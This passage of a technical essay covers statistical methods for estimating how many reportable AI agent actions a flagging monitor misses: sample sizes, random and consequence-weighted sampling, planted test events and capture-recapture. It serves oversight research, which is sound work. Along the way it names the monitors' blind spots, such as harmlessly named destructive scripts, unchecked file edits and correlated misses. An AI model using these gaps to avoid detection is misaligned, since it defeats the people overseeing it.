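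| Recall to demonstrate, with 95% confidence | Test events, all caught | Chance of passing if true recall is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 87% |
| 90% | 29 | 75% |
| 95% | 59 | 55% |
| 99% | 299 | 5% |

A team that plans to allow one miss needs 93 events to demonstrate 95% recall. It has to set the number of events and allowed misses in advance, because adding events after a miss until the test passes would weaken the guarantee.

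The upper limit is also a poor estimate of the miss rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn that using such limits to be cautious can lead to worse decisions later. Suppose a team knows from thousands of events that its present flagging step misses 8%. A new step has caught all 20 of its test events, so the upper limit on its miss rate is 14%. Comparing 14% with 8% would favour the old step. But if all miss rates were equally plausible before the test, the chance that the new step misses less than 8% is above 80%. Winkler and colleagues recommend using everything already known about the rate, and accounting for the full range of uncertainty when making the decision.

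### When the cases are not independent

The formula assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the same population as future cases. Gao points out that it isn't enough for the cases to be interchangeable. Suppose the classifier either understands or misreads the user's instructions for the whole test. The order of the 59 cases would make no difference, but together they would amount to one observation.

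Planted events often share a template. If a team builds 59 events from six templates and the flagging step treats all versions of a template alike, the test has only six independent cases. Catching every event would then support a claim of at least 61% recall, not 95%. Runs have a similar problem, because 59 runs on one project in one week involve much the same code and users.

The result also applies only to the mix of events the team tested. If ten of the 59 events were deletions, catching all ten supports a claim of only 74% recall for deletions. The guarantee also doesn't hold if the team retests until it passes. A flagging step with a true recall of exactly 95% has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 59 events. A team that adjusts the instructions and retests on new events after each failure would have about a 50% chance of passing within 14 attempts, even if none of the adjustments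 helped.

### Checking unflagged actions at random

A random sample of the log can reveal missed events that nobody has noticed. In the running example, an average run leaves 4,976 unflagged actions, with 0.85 missed reportable events among them. Someone who checks 100 of these actions at random has a 1.7% chance of finding a missed event. If they find none, they learn little about that run, because by the rule of three, up to 3% of the unflagged actions, or about 150, could still be missed events.

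Over 1,000 runs, the same sampling covers 100,000 actions and finds about 17 of the 850 missed events. The sample contains about one in 50 unflagged actions, so finding 17 events gives an estimate of about 850 missed. If the team has also confirmed 4,150 real flags, estimated recall is 4,150 / 5,000, or 83%. With 17 events found, the 95% interval is about 75% to 89%, counting only sampling error. That is a little narrower than the interval from Anthropic's 52 cases, and the estimate doesn't depend on someone having noticed the events beforehand. Reviewing the sample takes about 278 hours at ten seconds per action and over 3,300 hours at two minutes.

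The estimate gives almost no information about severe events. The flagging step misses 8.5 of them in 1,000 runs, and the sample finds an average of 0.17 of those, so it has about a 16% chance of finding any. If the flagging step caught 83% of minor events but no severe ones, overall recall would fall only from 83% to 82%, which is well within the sampling error. The sample would contain about one of the 50 missed severe events.

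Auditors use discovery sampling to find at least one example of a problem if its rate exceeds a set limit. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Audits of Grant or Contribution Programs* lists it as a variant of attribute sampling, which estimates how many items have a given characteristic. The formula that gives 59 cases for a limit of 5% also works for much lower limits, but the samples become very large. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the missed severe events in 1,000 runs, the team would need to check about 1.75 million actions, more than a third of all unflagged actions.

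The reader checking the sample also has to recognise the events in it. When a study reports no harm from a treatment, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. If a reader recognises the same share of real events among flagged and unflagged actions, the two errors cancel and the recall estimate is still correct. But missed events are rarer and probably less conspicuous. A reader who recognises half of the flagged events and a quarter of the missed ones would estimate recall at 91% instead of 83%.

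### Sampling by potential consequence

A sample is much more likely to include severe events if actions that could do more damage are sampled at a higher rate. Auditors have long done the same with items of higher dollar value. The GAO manual gives the example of examining every inventory item worth more than $10 million and sampling the rest.

Monetary-unit sampling, also called dollar-unit sampling, applies the same idea by making an item's chance of selection rise with its dollar value. The auditor treats an account as a row of dollars, picks dollars at a fixed interval and examines each item that contains one. With an interval of $300,000, a $500,000 item is certain to be in the sample, and a $1,000 item has a chance of one in 300. If the $1,000 item is selected and is overstated by $100, the auditor multiplies the error by 300 and projects $30,000 onto the account.

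*Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* traces the method to Kenneth Stringer, who began looking into statistical sampling for his accounting firm in the late 1950s. Most items in an account are correct, so a sample may contain no errors. The usual interval formula, which assumes a bell curve, then gives an error of zero with no uncertainty. The formula also fails when the sample contains a few errors. In one simulation with 100 sampled items and errors in 1% of the account, the true error exceeded the interval's upper end 48.5% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%.

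An agent's actions have no book value, but a fixed rule can sort them by what they could damage. Suppose the rule picks out 50 of the 4,976 unflagged actions in each run, such as commands that reach production data or other people's files, and these actions include 80% of the missed severe events. The 50 and the 80% are illustrative. The next table compares two ways of allocating 100 checks per run over 1,000 runs, assuming that missed minor events are spread evenly over the unflagged actions.

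| What the team checks in each run | Missed severe events found, out of 8.5 | Missed minor events found, out of 841.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unflagged actions at random | 0.17 | 17 |
| The 50 high-consequence actions and 50 others at random | 6.8 | 17 |

The weighted sample finds 40 times as many severe events for the same amount of work. Even if the class contained only 20% of the missed severe events, the sample would find about 1.8 per 1,000 runs. Checking the 50 actions in every run amounts to making them an always-listed class. A team that can't do that could check them in a random tenth of the runs and still find about 0.7 severe events per 1,000 runs, four times as many as with the full random sample.

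The margin of error for the estimate of common misses grows by roughly 40%. About half of the 17 minor events now come from the class that the team checks completely, so each of those represents only itself, while each of the others represents about 99 events. To keep the estimate unbiased, the team has to count each event it finds as 1 divided by the chance that the sample would include it, as the auditor does with the $1,000 item.

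Monetary-unit sampling works only if each item has a known value and cannot contain an error larger than that recorded value. Agent actions can violate both conditions. A script with a harmless name may delete a production table, but if a rule rates it as trivial, it would almost never be selected. Auditors examine items with a recorded value of zero separately because those items have no chance of selection. A team should likewise give every action some chance of selection, including file edits that skip the flagging step.

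When recorded values may be too low, auditors can sample from a related population. For example, they can look for unrecorded debts by selecting payments made after the end of the year. For an agent, the team could select changes from the production database's own history and trace each one to the action that caused it. This can uncover the script regardless of its name.

### Planting test events

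Severe events are rare, so waiting for enough of them to measure recall can take years. A team can instead insert dangerous commands into copies of real logs and run the flagging step on the copies. Nobody executes the commands, and the team knows how many there are. The team can also measure the reader detection rate by planting entries in a report, much as Anthropic's research vendor planted dangerous commands among permission prompts.

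The main objection is that planted events may be easier to catch than real ones. Their writers can include only events they think of, and the classifier's developer may have thought of the same ones. Auto mode missed 5.7% of synthetic exfiltration attempts and 17% of real overeager actions, but this is only weak evidence for the objection because the two sets contain different kinds of event. Sending secrets to an outside server may be easier to recognise than going beyond a vague request, although many of the synthetic attempts were disguised.

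If the flagging step missed 17% of events as hard as the planted ones, its chance of catching all 59 would be about one in 60,000. A team that measured 17% on real cases and then got a perfect score on planted ones should suspect that the planted ones were easier, unless the flagging step had improved in the meantime. Carter and Woolson cite a similar warning from medicine, that a diagnostic test with no false negatives in a small sample can create unreasonable optimism.

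Suppose real events are missed three times as often as planted ones, which is about the ratio of miss rates between Anthropic's two test sets. Catching all 59 planted events would then support a recall of 85% for real events instead of 95%. The upper limit on the chance of a severe event after an empty report would rise from about 0.3% to 0.8%. Basing planted events on real incidents makes them more realistic, but known incidents don't include the kinds that nobody noticed.

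### Estimating the total from two flagging steps

Capture-recapture estimates the number of missed events without searching the unflagged log. Biologists use it to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

With two flagging steps, the events that the classifier caught are the marked fish and the agent's disclosures are the second catch. Let A be the number of real events that the classifier flags, B the number that the agent discloses, and C the number on both lists. If the two steps miss events independently, the share of the agent's disclosures that the classifier also caught, C / B, estimates the classifier's recall. The estimated total is then

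A / (C / B) = A × B / C.

Suppose that in 1,000 runs the classifier catches 4,150 of 5,000 reportable events and the agent discloses 2,500. The estimate depends on how many events the classifier catches and the agent also discloses.

| How the misses relate | Events on both lists | Estimated total | Estimated recall of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2,075 | 5,000 | 83% |
| The agent discloses 17% of the events the classifier misses | 2,358 | 4,400 | 94% |
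| The agent discloses only what the classifier catches | 2,500 | 4,150 | 100% |

The true total is 5,000 in every row. When the two steps tend to miss the same events, too many events appear on both lists and the estimated total is too low. In the last row, the estimate implies that the classifier missed nothing, although it actually missed 850 events. Collecting more runs would not help, because events that both steps missed are on neither list. If the agent were especially good at disclosing what the classifier misses, the estimated total would be too high.

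A random sample of actions that neither step flagged can test the assumption that the two steps' misses are independent. If they are, about 425 events in the 1,000 runs are on neither list, and checking 100 unflagged actions per run would find eight or nine of them in total. If the agent discloses only what the classifier catches, 850 events are on neither list, and the sample would find about 17. Without this check, a capture-recapture estimate of the total is best treated as a minimum when both steps rely on the same user messages.

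### What a report has to state

A report needs to state the counts of examined and unexamined actions, its flags by tier, its recall estimate and the sample size behind that estimate. The next table gives example entries for one run of the running example. The number of unexamined edits is illustrative.

| Figure | Example entry | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Actions examined | 5,000 | How much of the run the flagging step covered |
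| Actions not examined | 2,300 file edits inside the project directory | Where an event could have occurred without any chance of a flag |
| Flags by tier | 0 immediate notices, 24 list entries | Whether the silence covers the whole report or only its top tier |
| Sample size | 100 unflagged actions at random in this run, none reportable; 100,000 over the last 1,000 runs, 17 reportable | How much checking supports the recall estimate |
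| Estimated recall | 83% for reportable events (75% to 89%); no separate estimate for severe events | How much a lack of flags should reassure the reader |

Most of these figures come from the software that already keeps the log, but recall has to be measured across many runs. The GAO manual requires auditors to document how they selected a sample, how they chose its size and how they checked that the population was complete. A team can put the same details in a linked note to keep the report short.

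The recall entry needs a confidence interval and the kind of events used to measure it. A recall of 100% could come from catching all of just five planted events, which would show only that recall is at least 55%, at 95% confidence. Severe events need their own entry because a random sample will consist almost entirely of minor ones. If the team has no estimate for severe events, "not measured" is more useful than the 83%.
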